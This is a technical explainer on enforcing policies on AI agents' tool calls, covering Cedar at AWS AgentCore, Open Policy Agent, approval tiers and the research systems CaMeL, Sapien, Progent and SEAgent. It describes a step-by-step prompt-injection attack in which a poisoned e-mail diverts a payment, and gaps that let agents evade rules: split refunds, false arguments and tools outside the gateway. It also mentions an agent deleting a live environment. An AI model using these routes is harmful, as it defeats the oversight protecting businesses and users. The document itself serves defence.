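Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent decides to refund a customer $120. The language model inside the agent can only produce text requesting a tool, and ordinary software then makes the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong at this step, because a model that may be mistaken or manipulated cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. The call goes through AgentCore Gateway, a service between agents and their tools.

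1. The agent asks the gateway for a list of tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the current rules would always refuse.
2. The model chooses the refund tool and fills in its arguments, including the amount. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway with a token, a record from the login system that identifies the user.
3. The gateway turns the call into a request to the policy engine. The user's identity comes from the token, the action from the tool's name and the amount from the arguments.
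4. The engine compares the request with the rules and returns allow or deny.
5. If the decision is allow, the gateway passes the call to the refund tool, which pays the customer. If it is deny, the tool never receives the call. AWS logs the decision either way.

The agent proposes a refund, the policy engine approves or denies it, and the refund tool carries it out. The gateway enforces the policy engine's decisions and refuses every call until the company writes rules that permit some. The agent cannot edit those rules because they are outside its code.

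A company can also run rules in a log-only mode, which records what the engine would have decided without blocking anything. This is a sensible way to try out new rules, but if the company forgets to switch to enforcement, actions that the rules forbid will still go through.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar request has four parts:

- The principal is the user or agent that wants to act.
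- The action is what it wants to do, such as pay a refund.
- The resource is what it wants to act on, such as a particular refund.
- The context holds other facts, such as the time or the tool's arguments.

Each rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", specifies the principals, actions and resources that it covers, and may add conditions. The engine then combines the rules in a fixed way:

allow = at least one permit rule matches, and no forbid rule matches

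The first half of this formula denies requests by default, and the second half lets a prohibition override any permission. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* warns that an exception to a forbid rule only stops that rule from applying, so the request still needs a permit rule.

The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, so a misplaced permission can't disable a prohibition as it can in an ordered list. Cedar rules have no side effects, so evaluating one never changes data. They also have no general loops, so evaluation always finishes. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same request, data and rules always produce the same decision.

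Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot stop an agent from splitting a $900 refund into two of $450 to stay under a $500 limit.

### A rule set for refunds

The shop is a made-up example with three rules. Its refund agent may pay up to $500 without approval. It may pay up to $5,000 if a manager has approved the refund. Nobody may approve a refund that they requested.

The shop records the amount of each refund and who requested it. When a manager approves a refund, the shop's approval system adds the approved amount to the record. The agent supplies only the refund's number, and the other facts come from the shop's database.

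```
// Rule 1: The refund agent may pay up to $500 by itself.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.amount <= 500 };

// Rule 2: It may pay up to $5,000 if a manager has
// approved this refund for exactly this amount.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.amount <= 5000 &&
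  resource has approvedAmount &&
  resource.approvedAmount == resource.amount
};

// Rule 3: Managers may approve refunds.
permit (
  principal in Team::"managers",
  action == Action::"ApproveRefund",
  resource
);

// Rule 4: Nobody may approve a refund they requested.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ApproveRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.requestedBy == principal };
```

Dana and Luis are both managers. Dana asks the agent to refund a customer $900.

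| Request | Matching permit rule | Matching forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a different customer's $120 refund | Rule 1 | None | Allow |
| The agent pays Dana's $900 refund before anyone approves it | None | None | Deny |
| Dana approves the $900 refund | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Deny |
| The agent pays the $900 refund after Luis approves it | Rule 2 | None | Allow |

Luis can approve the refund because rule 3 covers him and rule 4 does not. The agent can't approve anything, since it isn't on the managers' team. A careful shop would also explicitly forbid agents from approving refunds, in case somebody adds an agent to the team by mistake.

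Rule 2 compares the two amounts so that nobody can raise the refund to $4,900 after Luis has approved $900. GitHub's option to cancel approvals after a new commit serves the same purpose.

Rule 4 is only as reliable as the shop's records. If the agent creates the refund record and the shop lists the agent as the requester, Dana can approve her own refund without breaking the rule. The shop has to record the person who asked the agent for the refund, as GitHub does when it doesn't count a developer's approval of a change they asked Copilot to make. The agent must also be unable to write to the approved-amount field.

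### The same approval at Amazon's gateway

The shop could run these rules in its own software, but AgentCore would not accept them as they stand. AWS does not let AgentCore rules define new kinds of record, such as a refund, so the rules can mainly use the call's arguments and labels from the user's token. If the shop made the manager's approval an argument, the agent could claim approval it did not have.

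AWS addresses this limitation with Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier actions in the same session. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, lists human approval for high-value actions as one use of such rules.

In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. The policy engine records the tool's response itself, so the agent can't invent one. Such a condition can cover at most 24 hours, and only events in the current session, so if a manager approves a refund on Friday evening, the agent will need a new approval on Monday morning.

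The sample rule does not check who approved the sale. Duties are separate if the approval tool asks a manager who had no part in the request, but the rule is also satisfied if the person who asked for the sale approves it. The shop would therefore have to enforce its ban on approving one's own refunds inside the approval tool, or add a condition to the rule that checks who approved.

### How to ask a person

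Cedar can return only allow or deny. Under the shop's rules, it denies unapproved refunds of both $900 and $9,000, although a manager's approval would let the agent pay only the $900 refund. Software around the engine has to distinguish between these cases.

One way is to query the engine twice. When it denies the $900 refund, the software sends a second, hypothetical request in which a manager has already approved that amount. The engine allows this one, so the software sends the refund to a manager. The engine still denies the hypothetical version of the $9,000 refund, so the software stops without sending it to a manager. The extra request is harmless because evaluating a Cedar rule doesn't change anything.

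A simpler method is to return the refusal to the agent and let it seek approval. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The refusal includes a reason and sometimes a hint about what would make the action acceptable. The agent may then choose a safer action, request approval or abandon the task. If it ignores the hint, the refund stays blocked, so the worst result is that a customer is left waiting.

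Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, needs less software around it. Its rules are in a language called Rego and can return more than two answers. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that uses this for AI agents. Its rules can return "allow", "deny" or "requires-approval", and the last of these pauses the agent until a person responds. The shop could write:

```
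# Refunds between $500 and $5,000 wait for a person.
decision := {
  "decision": "requires-approval",
  "reason": "refund over $500"
} if {
  amount := data.refunds[input.args.refund_id].amount
  amount > 500
  amount <= 5000
}
```

The two systems also differ in other ways that affect how well they separate duties.

| | Cedar at AgentCore | Open Policy Agent with AI SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Possible decisions | Allow or deny | Allow, deny or requires approval |
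| If no rule matches | Deny | Allow, unless the author adds a default of deny |
| If the engine fails to load or respond | Not part of Cedar's decision rules | Deny |
| Where the check happens | At the gateway, outside the agent's code | In the software that runs the agent, before it calls a tool |
| Earlier actions | Only with Dogwood | Available to every rule |

The default, which applies when no rule covers a call, matters most. A shop that writes only the Rego rule above would hold a $900 refund for approval but let a $9,000 one through. One more line fixes this, but somebody has to remember to write it. AI SDK also has an optional function, meant for testing, that allows every call if the software finds no policy. In a live system, one missing setting could then remove the approver.

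"Requires-approval" also doesn't specify whose approval the agent needs. In a chat application, the obvious person to ask is the user, who may have requested the refund. Cedar takes more work here, but the shop's rules treat approving as an action like any other, so they can forbid Dana from approving.

Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, found it 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. That speed probably matters little to an agent whose model takes seconds to decide what to do next. Cedar's restrictions also make it possible to prove properties of the rules, which is a stronger argument for using it.

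### Three tiers of action

The company still has to decide which actions need a person's approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and by how easily the company can undo them, then encoding the tiers as Cedar rules.

| Tier | AWS's description | Example at the shop | What the engine returns |
|---|---|---|---|
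| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Look up an order | Allow |
| Notify | Medium risk | Change a delivery address | Allow, while other software alerts staff |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Pay a $900 refund | Deny until a manager's approval is on record |

Deleting a live environment, as Kiro did at AWS, belongs in the approve tier or behind a forbid rule. A $120 refund is harder to place because the risk is low, but the shop may not get the money back. Taken literally, AWS's description would require a manager's approval for every small refund, which would soon lead to approval fatigue. Limiting the amount, as rule 1 does, seems a reasonable compromise.

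AWS also advises companies to set a time limit for reviews, so that an agent doesn't wait forever for an absent manager. When the time runs out, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which for a refund is to refuse it. Companies should also log who decided, when and why, and watch the length of the queue.

AWS's advice on what the reviewer should see is more questionable. Its list includes a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. The agent's reasoning may help a busy manager, but it may also persuade her to repeat the agent's mistake. She would judge more independently if she saw the customer's order before the agent's reasoning.

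### What a company can prove about its rules

A company can test a set of Cedar rules by trying some requests and checking the decisions. It can also check every possible request at once. Software translates the rules into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for a request that would violate a given property. If the solver establishes that no such request exists, this proves that the property holds for every request. Cutler and colleagues report that translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average for their sample applications.

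AWS runs checks of this kind when a company writes rules for AgentCore or attaches them to a gateway. Its article on choosing Cedar gives examples of what they can find:

- A rule that never allows anything. It permits refunds only for customers who are in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, but each customer has one tier.
- A rule that always allows. It permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.
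- Two rules that conflict. One permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, and another forbids Gold and Platinum customers' refunds below $500, so no Gold customer can get a refund.
- A change that allows more than its author may expect.

The last of these is the hardest for a person to see. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains a limited-edition product. The author then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. The analysis marks the new rules as "more permissive" for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

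A reviewer who approves rule changes should see this kind of report alongside the new text, because it provides evidence that does not depend on the reviewer reading the rule the same way its author does.

Comparing two rule sets can also prove that a limit holds for every request. Suppose the shop has 60 rules and wants to check that they never let the agent pay more than $5,000. It copies the rules, adds one that forbids such payments, and checks whether the two sets are equivalent. If they are, the extra rule blocked nothing, so the original rules never allowed those payments. If they are not, the solver produces an example of a payment over $5,000 that the original rules allow.

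These proofs cover what the rules allow, given the facts in the request and the shop's records. They cannot show that $500 is the right limit or that Luis looked at the order before approving the refund.

### How Cedar's designers tested the engine

A proof about rules is useful only if the engine applies them correctly. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked this. They first wrote a readable model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, while the production version, written in Rust, has 15,693.

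They then proved properties of the model, including that it denies requests by default, that forbid rules take priority, that the order of rules doesn't matter and that evaluation always finishes. While attempting the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for mistakes before use. One could make the validator run forever.

The proofs apply to the model, not to the Rust code that customers use. To check that the two agree, the team generates millions of random rules and requests and runs them through both. If the results differ, one of them has a bug. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day. These tests, together with random tests of parts that have no model, found 21 more bugs.

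One of these was in outside software that Cedar used to read internet addresses, and the team replaced that software. Another arose because the two versions measured the length of text in different units. The team decided that the text-length feature would confuse users and removed it.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. Most of them worked at Amazon, so disclosing these bugs makes their account more credible. In one, the Rust version implemented the "in" operation incorrectly. Rule 3 uses this operation to check whether somebody is a manager, so a mistake there could in principle let the wrong person approve a refund. The paper doesn't describe what the bug did in practice, and the developers fixed it along with the others. The tests also missed the bug that could make the validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.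 It took a proof to find it.

This is far more evidence than most companies have about their human approvers, but it covers only the Cedar engine. The gateway that turns an agent's call into a Cedar request is separate software, and an error there could send the wrong request to an engine that works correctly.

### Rules that differ from what the author meant

A mistake in a company's own rules is probably more likely than a bug in the engine. If a rule causes an error during evaluation, for example because a typo makes it refer to a field that does not exist, Cedar ignores that rule and decides based on the others.

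Ignoring a rule that fails is safe for permit rules, because it can only lead to more refusals, but it is dangerous for forbid rules. If the shop's developer types "requestdBy" in rule 4, the rule fails every time and Cedar ignores it. Rule 3 still works, so Dana can approve her own refund. Nobody is likely to complain, since no legitimate request is refused.

The validator catches this misspelling if the shop gives the validator a description of the shop's records. But according to Cedar's documentation, validation is optional, and the engine will evaluate rules that have not passed it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, takes a safer approach and refuses the call whenever evaluation causes an error, according to its *Cedar Authorization* documentation.

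The shop could also write the separation into rule 3, so that a manager may approve a refund only if the record names someone else as the requester. A spelling mistake would then stop all approvals, and managers would report it within hours.

Other mistakes are valid Cedar. Strands Agents gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from releasing software to "production" but doesn't stop a release to "prod" or "Production", because the text must match exactly. A rule that permits only "staging" and "dev" avoids the problem, since default deny blocks every other spelling.

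AgentCore also lets people write rules in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The service then validates the result and checks it for rules that allow everything or nothing, and the model uses any errors to correct its translation. These checks catch many mistakes, but they can't detect a plausible rule that differs from what the author wanted.

*Understanding Cedar policies*, a page in AWS's documentation, states that refunds should be limited to "$500 or less", but the rule below it permits only amounts under $500. The rule is valid and neither always allows nor always refuses requests, so a general check would not flag it. A refund of exactly $500 would fail, and the customer would probably complain. But the same mistake in a forbid rule could let a payment through unnoticed.

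AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against vague conditions, such as allowing transfers when the amount is "reasonable", and against ambiguous logic. "Allow when A or B and C" has two meanings. If A is "the refund is under $500", B is "a manager has approved it" and C is "the customer's identity is confirmed", the shop would, under one reading, pay small refunds to people it has not identified. Someone who knows what the shop wants but didn't write the English rule should therefore test the translated rule on a few requests on each side of every limit. The writer shouldn't do this because they already know what the sentence was supposed to mean.

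AWS is extending this approach. In December 2026 it announced a preview of Greenlight, which turns plain-language instructions into rules that software checks separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that Greenlight will also derive rules from a company's existing processes, its security policies and its agents' past behaviour. Using past behaviour is risky because if an agent has been using overly broad permissions, a rule based on its history could make them official.

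### False facts and unrequested actions

A correct rule can still produce the wrong decision if the facts it uses are false. AWS distinguishes between facts from the user's token, which the model can't change, and the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from the token, but the number of items and the product types come from the agent. AWS points out that the rule rejects values outside the permitted range. A false value inside that range would still pass this check.

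Whether this matters depends on what the tool does with the argument. If an agent understates the amount of a refund, the tool pays the smaller amount, so the limit still holds. But another rule in AWS's article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order and takes the order date from the agent's call. If the refund tool does not use that date, an agent can enter a recent one and get an old order refunded. Detailed refusals make this easier, because an agent told that the order is too old knows which field to change. The shop should look up the date in its own records, or have the tool do so.

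Dogwood partly solves this. In AWS's example, an agent can transfer money only to an account that an earlier balance check returned. This stops the agent from making up an account number. A manipulated agent might still satisfy the rule by checking the balance of the attacker's account first, if the balance tool accepts any account.

Since June 2026, AgentCore rules can also use results from Guardrails, Amazon's service for detecting harmful content and attempts to manipulate a model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule could refuse any call that Guardrails scores as too much like an attack. The rule is exact, but the score is a judgement about what a text means, so it brings back misses and false denials. AI SDK recommends using policy rules only for exact checks on specific fields and leaving questions of meaning to a separate classifier.

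An action can also satisfy every rule even though nobody asked for it. Rule 1 lets the agent pay a $120 refund to a customer who only wanted to know when a parcel would arrive. Oracle's A-Team has built a prototype that adds a check for this. According to the team, the prototype locks in the user's request at the start and compares each action with it, while Open Policy Agent separately applies the company's rules. If a user asks for a sales report and the agent tries to delete the file, the prototype blocks the deletion even though the user has permission to delete it. The team gives no error rates for either check. Comparing an action with a request is harder than comparing an amount with a limit, so the two checks may not be equally reliable.

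### Tools outside the gateway

AgentCore applies its rules only to calls that go through the gateway. If the shop's agent pays a refund through a saved login instead, the log will contain no refusals, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent followed the rules.

AWS warns that, even within Amazon's systems, Dogwood's conditions about earlier actions do not control calls from a gateway to agents or tools hosted in a different AWS account or region. A company that splits its systems across several regions could easily overlook this.

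A tool that can do many things creates a similar gap. AI SDK gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to use its code-publishing tool but can run commands on a computer. If the rules check only the tool's name, the agent can still publish the code by running a command. The documentation recommends identifying the action each command would perform, applying the same rule as for the dedicated tool, and refusing any command too complicated to interpret. An approved program may still do more than its command suggests, so AI SDK advises running it in a sandbox.

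The simplest protection for the shop is to let only the refund tool hold credentials that can send money, and to make the tool accept calls only from the gateway. An agent that finds another route to the payment company then lacks the credentials to send money.

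## CaMeL and Sapien: rules that follow the data and the history

A rule that checks one request at a time, as Cedar's rules do, can miss some harmful actions. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads a poisoned e-mail and pays $9,600 to the account number in it. If the policy engine checks only the supplier's name and the amount, it allows the payment, because nothing in the request shows that a stranger supplied the account number. Or suppose the online shop's agent splits a $2,400 refund into five refunds of $480. A manager must approve only refunds above $500, so none of the five needs approval.

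Two research systems address these cases. CaMeL records where each value in a request came from, and Sapien records what the agent has already done.

### How text in an e-mail becomes a payment

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no formal way to tell them apart, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, explain. An attack on the manufacturer's agent could go like this:

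1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the bill in the paper supplier's latest e-mail.
2. The model requests the e-mail tool, and the agent's software fetches the message.
3. The software adds the message to the text that the model is working from, alongside the clerk's request. One line of the message says that the agent must first send money to a different account.
4. The model treats this line as part of its task and requests the payment tool, with the attacker's account number as an argument.
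5. The software makes the call with the clerk's permissions, so the bank sees an ordinary payment from the manufacturer.

An attacker needs only a line in an e-mail, because the model that processes the e-mail also selects the next tool. The attack requires no access to the bank or to the agent's software.

AgentDojo is a benchmark for such attacks. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. In one bank case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account. Ordinary code then checks the bank's records to see who succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might manipulate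 it too.

In 2024 the best model completed less than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well. Those scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to compare defences. It makes defences look less useful than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted text sometimes replaces information the agent needs, such as the contents of the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish the task.

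### The poisoned e-mail in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, separates duties inside the agent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but no e-mails, files or web pages. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- The reader is a language model that extracts facts from untrusted text. It has no tools.
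- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks a policy before each call.

For the clerk's request, the planner might write a program like this simplified one:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Paper supplier")
bill = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
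```

The payment then goes through five steps.

1. The planner finishes the program before any model has read the e-mail, so an instruction in the e-mail can't add a fourth line.
2. The interpreter fetches the e-mail and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The reader extracts an amount and an account number. The e-mail may well fool the reader, but the reader can't make a payment. The worst it can do is return the attacker's account number.
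4. The interpreter gives both values the e-mail's untrusted label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates this with an e-mail address, which keeps its label after a model has extracted it from an untrusted message.
5. The third line requests a payment. The manufacturer's policy for the payment tool allows only account numbers from the clerk or the supplier file, so the interpreter refuses the call.

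Separating the planner from the reader protects the list of actions but not the account number, which only the labels protect. A labelling fault can therefore undo much of the protection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's released code lost the labels at step 4, and that 23.1% of the paper's attacks succeeded in CaMeL's normal mode and none succeeded in a stricter mode.

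The policy would also refuse the payment if the e-mail were genuine, since a real account number from an e-mail has the same label as a forged one. The manufacturer can avoid this false denial by giving the planner a tool that looks up the account number in the supplier file, which is a trusted source. The amount would still come from the e-mail, and one of the example policies in *CaMeLoT* refuses a payment if either the account number or the amount is untrusted. Under that policy, the plan should take the amount from the purchase order.

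### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL still allows vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in that test. SecureClaw's developers had little reason to maximize CaMeL's performance, so the 30% figure may be too low.

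Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed under both systems because it did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably reduce these failures. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks for breaking a policy. These were false denials, since there was no attacker, and 6 of the 16 banking tasks were among them.

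The test did not include the same model without CaMeL, so it can't show how many of the 22 failures were due to CaMeL's design. Some may have been, because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, while an ordinary agent can read the output first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to document the format of every tool's output to get reasonable results, but describes this as a modest, one-time job.

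Writing the policies takes more work because each tool needs its own, written as a Python function. Tallam and Miller, of the security firm SentinelAI, warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend a central set of rules in a language such as Rego.

Tallam and Miller would also make CaMeL less strict by asking users to confirm some calls that contain untrusted values, with stronger approval for payments and other irreversible actions. This would reduce false denials, but they acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue. The clerk would also need a source other than the e-mail to check the account number against.

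CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a clerk who pastes an attacker's text into the request passes that text directly to the planner. Information can also leak without appearing in a tool call's arguments. If a secret number determines how many times a plan contacts a website, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

### Rules about the order of actions

CaMeL's labels do not stop an employee from splitting a refund. If the employee asks for five refunds of $480, every amount comes from a trusted user, and the policy checks each call separately.

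The extension in *CaMeLoT* allows rules about a whole plan. Before the plan runs, software checks every path it could take against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends the planner an example to help it repair the plan. The researchers tested this on an agent that handles security alerts, using seven deliberately unsafe plans. In one, the agent disconnects a computer from the network without requesting approval. The extension caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed the tests to go beyond what CaMeL's rules can express.

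The approval rule in this test requires the plan to call the approval tool before disconnecting the computer, but it does not check whether the person approved. Unless the tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, an agent could disconnect the computer anyway.

### Sapien's automaton

Sapien's rules can use the answer. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, describes a system that writes a new policy for each task and enforces it while the agent works.

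Before the agent starts, a language model called the policy generator receives only the user's request and the documentation for the agent's tools. It drafts a policy, and a second call to the model checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and corrects it. The policy lists the sequences of tool calls that the agent may make. It can also set conditions on a call's arguments, including conditions that refer to the results of earlier calls.

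Sapien then turns the policy into an automaton, which is a set of states linked by transitions. Each state represents a point in the task, and each transition from it represents a call that the agent may make next. When the agent proposes a call, Sapien checks for a transition that matches the tool and its arguments. If there is one, the tool runs, and Sapien stores the result and moves to the next state. If there is none, Sapien blocks the call and stays in the same state. If a call matches two transitions, Sapien tracks both resulting states until a later call fits only one of them.

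The shop's refund rules could look like this in Sapien's language. The example is invented.

```
get_order(id="1182")@order
. ( pay_refund(id="1182", amount=PREDICATE(small))
  + ( ask_manager(id="1182")@answer
      . pay_refund(id="1182", amount=PREDICATE(approved)) ) )

def small(amount):
    return amount <= 500

def approved(amount):
    return (answer.result["approved_amount"] == amount
        and answer.result["manager"] != order.result["requested_by"])
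```

A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and "@" stores a call and its result under a name. The agent must read the order first. It may then pay up to $500, or ask a manager and pay exactly the amount the manager approved. Either way, it may pay only once.

Suppose Dana, one of the shop's two managers, has asked the agent for a refund of $2,400.

| What has happened so far | Proposed call | Decision |
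|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read the order | Allow |
| The agent has read the order | Pay $2,400 | Deny, because it is over $500 |
| The agent has read the order | Pay $480 | Allow |
| The agent has paid $480 | Pay another $480 | Deny, because no further calls are possible |
| The agent has asked for approval, and Dana approved $2,400 | Pay $2,400 | Deny, because Dana requested the refund |
| The agent has asked for approval, and Luis approved $2,400 | Pay $2,400 | Allow |

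The attempt to split the refund gets $480 out of the shop instead of $2,400. The last two rows show dynamic separation of duties, since Sapien compares the manager's name in the approval tool's result with the requester's name in the stored order.

This memory lasts only as long as the task. If Dana makes five separate requests for $480, Sapien starts five automata, and each allows one payment. AWS's Dogwood rules have the same weakness between sessions. The shop could fix most of this by storing the total already refunded on each order and having the first condition add it to the new amount. But if the five tasks run at the same moment, all of them may read a total of zero. The refund tool itself should therefore enforce the limit on the total.

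### What happens after a refusal

When Sapien refuses a call, it shows the agent which argument failed which condition and includes the condition's code. It does not prompt the user, which avoids approval fatigue. The drawback is that the agent must then find another way, and sometimes there isn't one.

Tiffany and colleagues measured how well agents recovered from refusals on two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks involving 32 applications, including GitHub and Google Workspace, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo's much shorter tasks, the agent's next call was allowed after only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Sapien had usually blocked the action the user wanted, such as a change to a scheduled payment.

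The policy generator caused many of these refusals. It writes the conditions without seeing the real data, so it has to guess what the data looks like. In one case, it required the hotel's name to be "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

Even so, agents using Sapien completed almost as many tasks as agents with no policy. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, they completed between one and five fewer, depending on which of four recent Google and Anthropic models they used. On 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts, compared with 45 without a policy.

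### What a hijacked agent could still do

Most tests of such defences plant an instruction and count how often the agent follows it, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists manipulation. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This method is well suited to studying separation of duties because it measures the protection that remains when the agent proposing actions is entirely untrustworthy.

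| Attacks that the policy ruled out | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

The simpler defence in the middle column also generates a policy for each task, but this policy only lists which tools the agent may use. It does badly on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals there require the same tools as the user's task. For example, an agent that is allowed to write a file can write the wrong thing in it.

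Sapien has trouble with this as well. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary was faithful to the original document. Sapien can put a narrow yes-or-no question about such matters to another language model. The researchers assumed these checks would stop no attacks, because an attacker might fool the second model too. In practice the checks would probably stop some, so the table probably understates Sapien's protection.

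Sapien's biggest drawback was the time it added. Depending on the model, an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it. Most of the difference came from writing the policy. On Toolathlon, where tasks take longer, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Progent and SEAgent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model write rules for each task, but each rule checks only a tool's name and arguments. The model revises the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, like the one that compares sets of Cedar rules, then checks whether a revision would allow anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but someone has to approve any that add permissions, which was necessary for 6% of revisions on AgentDojo. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks there from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though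 the simulated user approved every revision. When a person properly reviewed each set of rules, the share fell to zero.

SEAgent is a mandatory access control system, meaning that its rules apply to every agent and tool whatever the user has asked for. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each tool by how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy, and record how information flows between tools. One rule blocks sensitive actions after an agent has read unfiltered outside content. Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent from paying any invoice it had read in an e-mail. SEAgent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.14% to zero. The researchers report few false alarms, but measured them on other benchmarks. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas a default-deny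 system would block it.

| | What its rules can use | Who writes the rules | Result on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The source of each value | Developers, for each tool | No successful attacks in SecureClaw's test |
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | A model for each task, plus optional fixed rules | 1.0% of attacks succeeded |
| Sapien | Earlier calls and their results | A model for each task | 5–7% of attacks remained possible |
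| SEAgent | Labels on tools and the path of information | Developers or administrators | No successful attacks |

Sapien assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, so its figure is not comparable with the other three, which depend partly on whether the attack misled the model.

### Whether a model that writes the policy is a separate party

In Sapien's tests, the same language model acted as both the agent and the policy generator. This arrangement still separates duties fairly well against an outside attacker, because the policy generator never reads the poisoned e-mail and so can't be influenced by it.

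Sapien makes an exception when the user asks the agent to follow someone else's instructions. If the request is "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien first lets the agent fetch the list and then generates the rest of the policy from it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this reflects the user's wishes, because the user chose to have the agent follow the list.

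Progent is more exposed, since the model that revises its rules reads the results of tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on this model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver limits the damage because it detects every new permission, even if an attacker has fooled the model. But it can't determine whether the permission is justified, so this protection depends on whoever approves the revision.

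The policy generator is a much less independent check on honest mistakes. If a user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, Sapien's policy permits a reply to either. The three Citibank approvers of the Revlon payment had the same problem, because they shared a misunderstanding. Using a different model to write the policy might help, but that model would still work from the same ambiguous sentence.

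Formal proof does not entirely solve this either. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as code, and a program verifier then proves that the code meets a list of constraints. But a language model also writes the constraints, from the same request. If it misreads the request in the same way both times, the proof will succeed and the policy will be wrong. VeriGuard can catch this by asking the user about anything ambiguous, but when no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.

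A generated policy provides no separation of duties against the person who makes the request. If Dana asks for five refunds of $480, the policy generator should write a policy that permits them, because its job is to permit what the user asked for. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien does not second-guess the request. The shop could state its $500 limit in the refund tool's documentation, which the policy generator reads, but the generator might leave the limit out of the policy.

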